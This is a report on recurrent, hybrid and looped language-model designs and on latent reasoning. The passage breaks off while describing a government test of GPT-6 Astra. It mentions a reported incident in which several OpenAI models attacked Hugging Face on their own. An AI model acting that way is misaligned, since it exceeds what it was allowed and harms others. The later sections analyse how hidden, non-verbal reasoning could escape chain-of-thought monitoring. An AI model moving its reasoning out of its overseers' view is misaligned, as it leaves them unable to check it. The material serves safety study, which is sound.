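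Olmo Hybrid keeps the layout of Olmo 3 but replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. These recurrent layers have more parameters than attention layers, so the team made each layer slightly narrower. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and it processed training text slightly faster in a test before the main run. Both models trained on about six trillion tokens.

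The match was not perfect. Olmo Hybrid used a different schedule for the size of its training corrections, and a better mix of text that the institute had prepared for a larger Olmo 3 model. An early trial with the older mix showed similar trends. Mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected data, differed more because the team doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs.

During the main run, the hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on a large sample of web text with 35% fewer tokens. It needed 49% fewer to match the transformer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On six other benchmarks the saving ranged from 19% to 58%. The final scores were closer:

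| Type of test | Olmo 3, main run | Hybrid, main run | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid was worse at code after the main run and barely better after mid-training. This is surprising because the theory's main example is tracking variables in programs. Most of the code tests involve writing programs rather than tracing them, so they may not measure that ability, but the scores still don't support the theory.

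The hybrid's clearest advantage was on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for the transformer. Part of that gap came from a different way of handling word positions. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. The attention layers that the hybrid replaced could look back only about 4,000 tokens, which probably put the transformer at a disadvantage on long inputs. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored slightly higher.

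The hybrid's advantage was less consistent after further training on how to answer users. Among the versions that write out their reasoning, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU against the transformer's 74.9, but 66.2 against 69.6 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Among the versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage, the hybrid scored 10.1 on AIME against 23.5. Merrill and colleagues expect to close some of the gap, because they reused training data designed for Olmo 3 and the hybrid's scores depended heavily on software settings. A transformer that writes out its steps can already track state, so the recurrent layers may add less, but that would not explain why the hybrid fell behind.

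### Whether the savings grow with size

For a cleaner comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from about 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured each after five different amounts of text. Only the architecture differed. They then fitted a standard formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A lower *B* means the model needs less text to reach the same loss.

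With all five constants free, the estimates were too uncertain to compare. When the team fixed both exponents at 0.22, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs only a little over half as much text as the transformer to reduce the last term of the formula to the same value.

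The projections for larger models are much less certain. The central estimates are that a transformer needs 1.68 times as much text as a hybrid at seven billion parameters (95% interval 0.91 to 3.47) and 1.89 times as much at 70 billion (0.71 to 5.81). Both intervals include values below 1, which would mean the hybrid needs more text. The full-size run supports the seven-billion estimate, since 35% fewer tokens is a factor of about 1.5. The 70-billion estimate is extrapolated from models no larger than about one billion parameters.

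### Why expressivity might save data

It isn't obvious why being able to follow endless swaps should help a model answer exam questions. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on an existing theory of scaling, in which predicting text consists of a huge number of separate skills, ranging from very common to very rare. A model learns each skill once it has seen enough examples of it, and the loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

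The theory also assumes that a skill takes more examples to learn if the architecture cannot express it, because the model has to memorize common cases instead of finding a compact general method. Suppose a skill comes up once in every million tokens. If the model can express it and needs 1,000 examples, it will learn the skill after a billion tokens. If the model can't express it and needs 50,000 examples, it will take 50 billion tokens. A more expressive model therefore learns more of the rare skills from the same text. The theory predicts a lower *B* and unchanged exponents, and the experimental results match.

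This shows that the explanation is coherent, but the added assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Nobody has listed these skills or measured how many of them a transformer cannot express. The theorems' limits concern inputs that grow without bound, whereas most training passages involve only a few changes to track. If skills that a transformer cannot express are very rare in real text, the savings from expressing them should be small. Merrill and colleagues call the explanation plausible and warn against taking its exact numbers seriously.

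### Testing the explanation

Greater speed can't explain why the hybrid needed fewer tokens, because it only reduces the time needed to process each one. A better alternative to the expressivity explanation is that the hybrid is easier to train. Merrill and colleagues counted sudden jumps in the size of the training corrections, which are a sign of instability. The jumps became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence that the hybrid is more stable, and accept that stability may account for some of its advantage.

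The most direct test removes only the negative eigenvalues. The table shows how well the small models predicted text from mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks, in bits per byte (lower is better). The sizes are approximate because recurrent layers add parameters.

| Design | About 760 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
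| Hybrid without them | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid using Mamba-2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Removing the feature that made a large difference on the swaps task had almost no effect on ordinary text. The Mamba-2 results fit the expressivity explanation better, because the Mamba-2 hybrid stays within TC⁰ and did worse than the other hybrids. But it still beat the transformer at the smaller size, and Mamba-2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways.

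The finished model apparently did not learn the hard kind of state tracking either. Olmo Hybrid scored no better than chance at any length when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested it on swaps without special training. That ability is therefore unlikely to be the reason the model learned faster.

A weaker form of the explanation could still be right. Recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues can express every problem in which values only get replaced by new ones, such as tracking a person's location in a story, but a common theoretical model of transformers cannot express all of them. This kind of tracking is probably much more common in real text than long lists of swaps, which would explain why removing negative eigenvalues did no harm. But the two large Olmo models both scored only about 90% on it, so the test does not show a clear advantage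 for the hybrid.

Another way to look for the cause is to see which words the hybrid predicts better. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the same two models word by word. On average, the hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability when that word was a noun, verb or other content word, and about 2% more when it was a function word such as "the" or "of". Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated a long earlier phrase, which attention can copy. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets.

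This pattern fits Li and Merrill's hypothesis that recurrent layers help a model track the people and objects in a text, though they say they do not know why the layers help with content words. Content words are also harder to predict, which leaves more room for improvement, but the gain on them was still larger than on other words after Li and Merrill adjusted for difficulty and word frequency. They also compared an NVIDIA transformer with a hybrid that uses Mamba-2, which has no negative eigenvalues, but gave that pair less attention because the two models differ in several other ways.

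### What developers want from hybrids

Several developers had released hybrids with open weights before Olmo Hybrid came out. Merrill and colleagues list these among others:

| Model | Year | Recurrent layers | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H (NVIDIA) | 2025 | Mamba-2, with attention in 8% of layers | No |
| Falcon-H1 (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2025 | Mamba-2 alongside attention in every layer | No |
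| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 2025 | Mamba-2, with attention in 15% of layers | No |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | Kimi DeltaNet, with attention in 25% of layers | No |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | No |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | No |

The usual case for these designs is that they handle long texts more efficiently, because an attention layer's record of earlier tokens grows with the text. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, a full attention layer takes up 512 mebibytes of memory at 32,000 tokens, while one of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers takes up about one, however long the text is. This difference matters more for reasoning models because they generate so much text. For a planned round of reinforcement learning with outputs of 32,000 tokens, the team projected that text generation would take about 74,000 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,000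 with the hybrid. A software setting that the hybrid needed for reliable results raised its projection to 59,000.

The title of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H report describes the models as "accurate and efficient", and the title of the Kimi Linear report describes its design as "expressive" and "efficient". Merrill and colleagues present their argument as a departure from the usual one, writing that hybrids are valuable "not merely to reduce memory during inference".

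Developers' design choices are better evidence of whether they want expressivity than their papers' titles are. Mamba-2 does not take a model beyond TC⁰. Alibaba and Moonshot AI chose layers from the DeltaNet family but left out negative eigenvalues, even though Grazzi and colleagues had already shown that they were simple to add and did not slow training. Perhaps these companies tried them and saw no benefit, which would fit the results on ordinary text. Either way, a company that wanted expressivity for its own sake would have had little reason to leave them out.

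This weakens the claim that pressure for performance is pressure for expressivity. Developers want better results for less money, which can favor either more or less expressive designs. In 2017 the cheaper option was to drop recurrence. By 2025 the cost of processing long texts had given companies a reason to bring some of it back, mostly in forms that leave out the extra expressivity. But the same evidence gives little reason to expect companies to avoid more expressive models, because a developer that already uses Gated DeltaNet can add negative eigenvalues at almost no cost as soon as they prove useful.

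## Research models that reason without words

The recurrent layers in a hybrid model carry a summary forward through the text, but each layer's summary goes only to the same layer at the next position. The last layer's output still has to become a written token before the first layer can use it. Since late 2024, researchers have built language models that skip the token and send internal numbers back for more processing. This allows latent reasoning, in which a model works through several steps without writing them down. These designs test the supply premise more directly than hybrids do, because they add the long chains of ordered steps that a transformer lacks. They have improved small models on some tasks, but usually use more computation than the models' size suggests.

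### Coconut: the last hidden state becomes the next input

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds for one position in the text. Normally a model turns the last layer's hidden state into a token before the next forward pass.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this detour. Their method, developed at Meta and named Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), works like this:

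1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that switches it into latent mode.
2. It runs a forward pass and takes the hidden state after the last layer.
3. It uses that hidden state as the input at the next position, without choosing a token.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. A second marker switches it back, and it writes the answer as text.

The fed-back hidden states are called latent thoughts. There are no examples of good latent thoughts to train on, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and gradually removed the written steps. For a solution with three steps, the model first trains on all three. Next, two latent thoughts replace the first step, and the model is scored only on the remaining text. Two more then replace the second step, and so on until the answer is the only text left. Because the latent thoughts are trained only to help predict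 the later text, they don't have to encode the words they replaced.

Training with this method is slower than standard transformer training because each latent thought depends on the one before it. An example with six thoughts takes seven forward passes in a row, while a fully written solution takes one.

### Looped transformers: a block of layers repeats before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the recurrence inside the forward pass. Their model, Huginn, has only eight layers, in three groups:

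1. Two layers turn the text into hidden states, *e*.
2. Four middle layers take *e* together with a second set of hidden states, which starts out as random numbers, and produce an updated set. They then do the same with the updated set, as many times as required.
3. Two final layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token.

Each loop computes *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), where *R* is the middle block. With 32 loops, the eight layers produce 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Supplying *e* again on every loop keeps the process stable. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops.

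A looped transformer can train on ordinary text, without worked solutions, and it still processes all positions in parallel. Its hidden reasoning is more confined than Coconut's, because the model picks a token after the last loop and restarts from random numbers for the next token. Attention can still look up what the model computed at earlier positions.

### How much passes from one step to the next

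The table compares the most information each design can send back for further processing, assuming 16 bits for each internal number. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token would carry at most about 17 bits.

| Design | What goes back | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One token | About 16 or 17 bits |
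| Coconut, built on GPT-2 | One hidden state of 768 numbers | 12,288 bits |
| Huginn, from loop to loop | One hidden state of 5,280 numbers at each position | 84,480 bits per position |
| Huginn, from token to token | One token | 16 bits |

Models cannot use all of those bits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore multiplies the vector's length by an effective number of bits per entry, and still finds that a vector can carry far more bits than a token. Compression experiments support this finding. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers tuned input vectors until a language model could reproduce a given text from them. A one-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

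That shows how much a vector can hold when someone optimizes it for storage. A model in the middle of a problem may have far less information worth passing on. The comparison also exaggerates how much information a model loses by writing tokens, because attention also carries information between positions. Each layer can use numbers from earlier positions, though only those computed in lower layers, as Cai, Zhu and Arora point out in *The Temporal Residual* (2026). Latent reasoning lets more information pass from the top layer back to the bottom, where otherwise only the token does.

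### Whether Coconut's thoughts did the work

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and on two logic tests, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA problem gives a set of interconnected statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two conclusions follows. All the models started from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table gives accuracy in percent.

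| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Gradual training, fixed filler in place of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Gradual training, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Training on answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On arithmetic, Coconut used an average of 8.2 forward passes, six for latent thoughts and about two for the answer, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, but its accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower. On ProsQA, it was both faster and much more accurate, using 14.2 passes compared with 49.4.

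Hao and colleagues attributed the ProsQA result to search, because a latent thought can keep several paths open while a written step commits the model to one. In one example, the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a branch called "lempus". After another latent thought, it switched to a branch from a different starting point, with a probability of 0.87.

The middle rows of the table are a problem for this explanation, because models with no latent thoughts did almost as well on both logic tests. For *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained their own Coconut models and deleted the latent thoughts at test time. Accuracy on ProsQA fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The signs of search also appeared in a control model that had gone through the same gradual training with filler symbols instead of recurrence. The training schedule is probably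 what made these models good at ProsQA.

On arithmetic, however, the model did depend on the thoughts, since deleting them cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%. But it may have learned to rely on them more than it needed to, because the version that Hao and colleagues trained without thoughts reached 21.6%. The gap between Coconut and the filler version, about ten points, is probably the fairest estimate of what recurrence added.

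*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) interprets Coconut's scores as a trade-off: latent reasoning is good at exploring but bad at exact calculation because it keeps many possibilities open at once. The deletion test leaves little support for the claim about exploring. The claim about calculation fits the arithmetic scores, and adding latent thoughts does not seem to fix the problem. Hao and colleagues saw accuracy rise as they went from no latent thoughts per written step to one and then two. But in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the total number of latent thoughts rose from 6 to 21, while the speedup shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

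### What loops add and what they cost

Training Huginn took three attempts on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the first, the loops mixed the positions together until every token had the same hidden state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state coming in from the previous loop, so 32 loops gave the same perplexity as one. Small test models had shown neither problem. For the third attempt, which worked, Geiping and colleagues changed how the layers rescale their numbers and made each training update much smaller.

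The finished model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. On GSM8K, where it could also write out its steps, it scored up to 42% with 32 loops and zero with one. A better comparison is with a matched model that ran the middle block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the matched model solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model about 10%. The difference was smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts. The matched model scored 73.2% and the looped model 80.6%.

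The twin had the same number of parameters but did far less computation per token, so the test shows that extra loops help, but not that they are a good use of computing power. Huginn performed about as well as OLMo-7B, an early transformer from the Allen Institute with twice the parameters, but training Huginn took about as much arithmetic per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer.

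Ouro, a pair of looped models built by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, looks more impressive. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops but cut the number to four after seeing sudden spikes in the loss. The smaller model beat Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the math test GSM8K, 78.9 to 72.9, but scored lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 67.4 to 73.2. This fits the results of controlled experiments, in which looping helped a model combine facts but did not increase how many it could store per parameter. After both had been trained to write out their reasoning, the larger Ouro model scored lower than the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the 2025 AIME math competition, 50.3 to 66.7.

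With four loops, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro uses about as much compute per token as a ten-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 was trained on almost five times as much text, with a different mix of data, so comparing the two cannot show whether loops are worth the extra compute.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran the controlled version. They trained 116 models, all with the same effective depth of 20 layers, in which a middle block ran one, two, four or eight times. More loops meant fewer distinct layers, so the computation per token stayed nearly constant. They then fitted the usual scaling formula with one change. In place of the number of parameters, they used

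*N*(once) + *r*^φ × *N*(looped)

where *r* is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If it were 0, the repeats would be worthless. The best fit was 0.46. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, running a block four times is worth a little less than having two different blocks, although it costs as much to compute as four. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million and costs as much to train as one with a billion.

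This result concerns how well models predict text, and looped models do better on reasoning. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, highlights a comparison from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) between a model with 24 distinct layers and one with 12 layers run twice. After training on the same text, the looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems against 29.3 for the 24-layer model, even though it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. The advantage did not hold for every looped model. Six layers run four times beat the 24-layer model by half a point, but eight layers run three times and four layers run six times did worse.

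Extra loops also bring diminishing returns. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the loops added about the same number of points. Le and colleagues found that going from 16 loops to 32 raised Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from 64.7% to 65.2%. It also cut the model's output from 380 tokens a second to 201. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that standard software keeps a separate record of past tokens for every loop, so extra loops increase memory use as well as delay.

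### What the theory says about loops

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of what looping adds. It covers transformers with padding, blank symbols added after the input that give the model room for more parallel work. With a fixed number of layers and enough numerical precision, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the class expands to TC¹, which contains everything in NC¹, including the five-cups problem. In principle, a looped model could do one round of merging swaps per loop, so a list of 1,000 swaps would take about ten loops instead of 1,000 written lines.

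Loops save less time on problems that nobody knows how to split into parallel parts. If the number of loops grows as any fixed power of log *n*, the model can solve only problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve very quickly. A written chain of thought whose length is a fixed power of *n* can solve problems outside NC if some problems are inherently sequential, as most theorists assume. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) similarly finds latent reasoning more efficient for parallel work, but shows that the random choice of tokens in written reasoning allows approximate counting and sampling. These results complicate a common argument for switching to latent reasoning, that it is strictly more powerful in the limit. The argument holds for a model that can do both, since it can always reason in writing instead.

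The theory also requires the number of loops to grow with the input. Ouro uses at most four, so by that standard it is in the same class as an ordinary transformer. Its better reasoning scores must have some other cause, such as a tendency for repeated layers to learn more general methods. The hybrids' extra expressivity did not explain their better results either.

### Training recurrence from token to token

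Coconut trains slowly because its forward passes must run in order. Several designs from 2026 avoid this by guessing the recurrent states and then improving the guesses over multiple passes, each of which processes all positions in parallel. On the first pass, no position receives anything from the one before it. On the second, every position receives the state that the previous position produced on the first. Each further pass carries information one token farther. The states are approximate during training, but the model can use exact states when it generates text because it produces one token at a time anyway.

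In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two such passes in the last quarter of pretraining, which should increase training compute by about a quarter at most. Every layer could use the deeper layers' results from the previous token. A model with four billion parameters improved its average accuracy on 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0%. A smaller version matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as much text. Xiong and colleagues also found that the last layer, which Coconut uses, is not the best source of feedback, perhaps because it specializes in choosing the next token.

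Cai and colleagues added recurrence to a pretrained model, a 4.2-billion-parameter hybrid from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Their method adds only 2,752 parameters and starts with the recurrent connection switched off, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After five billion tokens of further training, it beat a version without recurrence by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025, and its solutions were 9% to 16% shorter. Each token of fine-tuning took 2.9 times as much computing power. When both versions had equal computing power, the recurrent model kept its lead on competition mathematics but only matched the other version on a broader set of tests.

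Training with two passes gave the lowest loss of any recipe when measured with two passes, but no improvement when the model generated text. The recipe that worked used six passes and traced errors through the last two. Companies usually choose designs by their loss, so a company could have kept the two-pass version and discarded the one that worked.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the recurrent model to reason without visible steps by replacing part of its written reasoning with meaningless filler tokens. It solved 21% of GSM8K problems when it answered at once and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The ordinary version gained nothing from the filler, and the recurrent one lost its gain when the researchers set its carried state to zero. This is better evidence of hidden reasoning than Coconut's logic scores. But the ordinary model does far better when it can write out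 its steps, solving more than 90% of the same problems.

*Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2025) lets a model do extra hidden computation by making temporary copies of a difficult position in the text and working on them in parallel. Models of up to 1.9 billion parameters learned to do this from ordinary text, and predicted text better than standard models with twice the training budget. Like padding, this method lets models compute more without the long ordered chains of recurrence.

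### Which arguments have held up

The Aether post on neuralese emphasized the loss of parallelism in pretraining and noted that no workaround had succeeded at scale. That objection is weaker now, because looped transformers keep the parallelism between positions, and training with a few passes recovers much of it for recurrence between tokens. These methods still need more computation, from a modest increase in Xiong and colleagues' design to nearly three times as much in Cai and colleagues'. The published experiments also involve models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Huginn's failed runs show that some problems can appear only at larger scale.

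The related point about delay has held up better. Every loop takes time in training and in use, and Schwethelm and colleagues' figures suggest that a company with enough memory for more distinct layers should usually use those instead of loops. Loops make the most sense where memory is scarce or the task is mostly reasoning.

The post argued that reinforcement learning would favor recurrence as it took up a larger share of training. Models generate their attempts one token at a time during this stage, so recurrence sacrifices less parallelism. The early results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues got no significant gain from reinforcement learning on Ouro. They blamed fast text-generation software that could not handle a varying number of loops, though the models may also have had little room left to improve. Cai and colleagues' model fell from 76% to 13% on its development problems when the training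 software only approximated the recurrent states. Saving and reusing the exact states fixed this, and the recurrent model still led by 4.2 points after 200 steps, down from 7.5. The fix is exact only if each attempt comes from the latest version of the model, which rules out a common way of speeding up large training runs.

The case for reasoning in words is that almost all training data is text, models have to produce text in the end, and distinct words may prevent small errors from building up. Coconut supports the first point, because it did worse than a model that answered immediately when it had no written solutions to start from. The gap between 40% and 90% on GSM8K is also hard to explain if words are merely a bottleneck. But these are arguments against replacing written reasoning, and the most successful recent designs keep it. They also do some of the work between the words, which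 increases their opaque serial depth (the longest chain of steps before something readable must appear).

Both sides also appeal to human thought. Hao and colleagues cite brain scans in which the language areas are mostly inactive during reasoning, and some people report having no inner monologue. On the other side, many others find that they think better on paper. None of this evidence makes the analogy between human and AI reasoning decisive.

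The post's argument from past failure has held up worst. It said that a successful recurrent model would probably need a drastically different architecture, because small changes to the transformer had not produced one. But Cai and colleagues' change adds less than one parameter per million. Xiong and colleagues mention that Inkling 2 Mini, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for each token, and OpenAI has built recurrence into GPT-6 Astra.

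## GPT-6 Astra: recurrence reaches a leading commercial model

In September 2026 a news report based on an anonymous source claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models on the market, runs some of its layers in a loop. Until then, evidence on looped transformers had come mainly from small research models. OpenAI's reply confirmed less than the reaction to it might suggest.

### The report, the reply and the release

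The technology publication The Information reported on Tuesday, September 1, two days before Astra's release, that the model uses recurrent depth. The claim came from a person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The next day, the publication ran a broadcast, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, about the risks of a "new looping reasoning architecture". In its own post about Astra's safeguards, *Path to Astra* (2026), also published on September 1, OpenAI promised extra monitoring of the model's chain of thought but did not mention recurrence.

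Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt thought it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if the story was accurate. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Some of the alarm came from an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened, and a model that did more of its thinking in internal numbers would leave them less of it to examine.

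OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on X that same evening, wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.

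The figure reassured some people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true. He called the clarification great news but urged companies to go no further in this direction. Greenblatt welcomed the openness but still wanted to know how easily OpenAI could increase the depth.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that a limited set of organizations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow over the next few days.

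### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his post. The main claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Who made it | What OpenAI's staff said |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's anonymous source | Pachocki did not deny it |
| The design is similar to Huginn's | The Information | Pachocki did not address it |
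| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | On the record, without supporting data |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information | Several researchers said so, by Kahn's account |
| Astra runs its loop three or four times | An outside researcher's guess | Pachocki gave no number |

Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the day a leading lab trained a large recurrent model, or one that was unmonitorable for some other reason, would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that "this day is not today". His post fits a looped Astra if he meant recurrence from one token to the next, but contradicts The Information's source if he meant recurrence of any kind. The first reading is more likely, because Pachocki had good reason to deny the report outright if it was false.

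On November 10, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Their summary mentions neither recurrence nor Astra, so it supports the general concern but does not confirm the report about Astra. Pachocki's September figure covers only the models OpenAI had at the time, so it does not show whether the later GPT-6.2 Astra loops its layers, or how often.

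### Why a company would want loops

Hashim says the commercial appeal is getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn adds that businesses had been complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, and mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

Savings that large are hard to reconcile with Schwethelm and colleagues' finding that repeating a block takes as much arithmetic as adding new layers but helps less. Looping does reliably save memory, because the model stores the repeated block only once.

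*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post whose author also wrote the earlier Aether post on neuralese, gives a worked example. Suppose that running layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. (Schwethelm and colleagues' formula gives the same number, since 2^0.46 is about 1.38.) A looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would then perform like an ordinary one with ten trillion, and would need over a quarter less memory. But if every layer ran twice, it would do as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether memory or compute is scarcer.

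Memory often limits speed because, for each token, the chips have to fetch the parameters before they can calculate anything. Once they have fetched a block of layers, running it again adds relatively little delay. A commenter under the post read the paper on Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, as showing that it runs about 30% faster than an unlooped model doing the same amount of computation, entirely because it uses memory better. The commenter called this "pretty cool" but not world-changing.

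Loops could also save money by shortening the written reasoning. OpenAI charges developers $50 per million output tokens for Astra, so a 10,000-token chain of thought would cost 50 cents. In one test on recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, OpenAI found that Astra used far fewer output tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often, though nobody has shown that loops were the reason. Astra's price is weak evidence of its running costs, because it matches the price of Anthropic's competing Claude Fable 5.

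Recurrence also benefits the developer, if not the customer. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's output, and Kahn points out that this is harder when part of the reasoning never appears as text.

### What a factor of two permits

Pachocki's figure refers to Astra's opaque serial depth. If GPT-4 took about 470 steps per token, as Qwen3-235B does, Astra could take up to about 940. That is still short compared with a written chain of thought, which runs thousands of forward passes in sequence.

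GPT-6 Astra is far from neuralese by some standards. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model relies primarily on text if it never takes more than 100,000 steps in a row without putting the information into words. He estimated that GPT-3's forward pass takes about 400 steps, so a model of that depth could run 250 loops per token and still meet that standard.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks this kind of limit is close to worthless. The specialists in circuit complexity he asked agreed that a limit on depth guarantees very little unless the limit is very low. He wrote that a depth in the hundreds is "a fake bound".

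The earlier cups example shows why both views are appealing. If a model tracks one swap per layer, doubling its depth lets it follow only twice as many swaps. But if a model has just enough depth to follow 1,000 swaps by merging them in pairs, doubling its depth could let it follow a million. The gain from doubling depth therefore depends on the methods that the model learns in training.

Experiments on open-weight models, cited in the post on Astra's architecture, suggested that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without written reasoning. If that relationship held up to twice the depth, the model could do tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on those experiments, warns that they had several confounders and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Still, an increase in depth "within a factor of two" could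 much more than double the length of task the model can do without written reasoning.

However, the recurrence does not take Astra beyond TC⁰, because a transformer with a fixed number of loops stays in the same class, as with Ouro. A 32-layer model run twice is somewhat less expressive than a 64-layer model run once, because both passes must use the same parameters. If Astra has only a few loops, OpenAI has added more computation per token, which makes the model more expressive only in the loose sense that a bigger transformer is.

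### The mathematics test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The institute gave Astra math competition problems and required it to answer in a single forward pass. It then estimated Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model has an even chance of solving.

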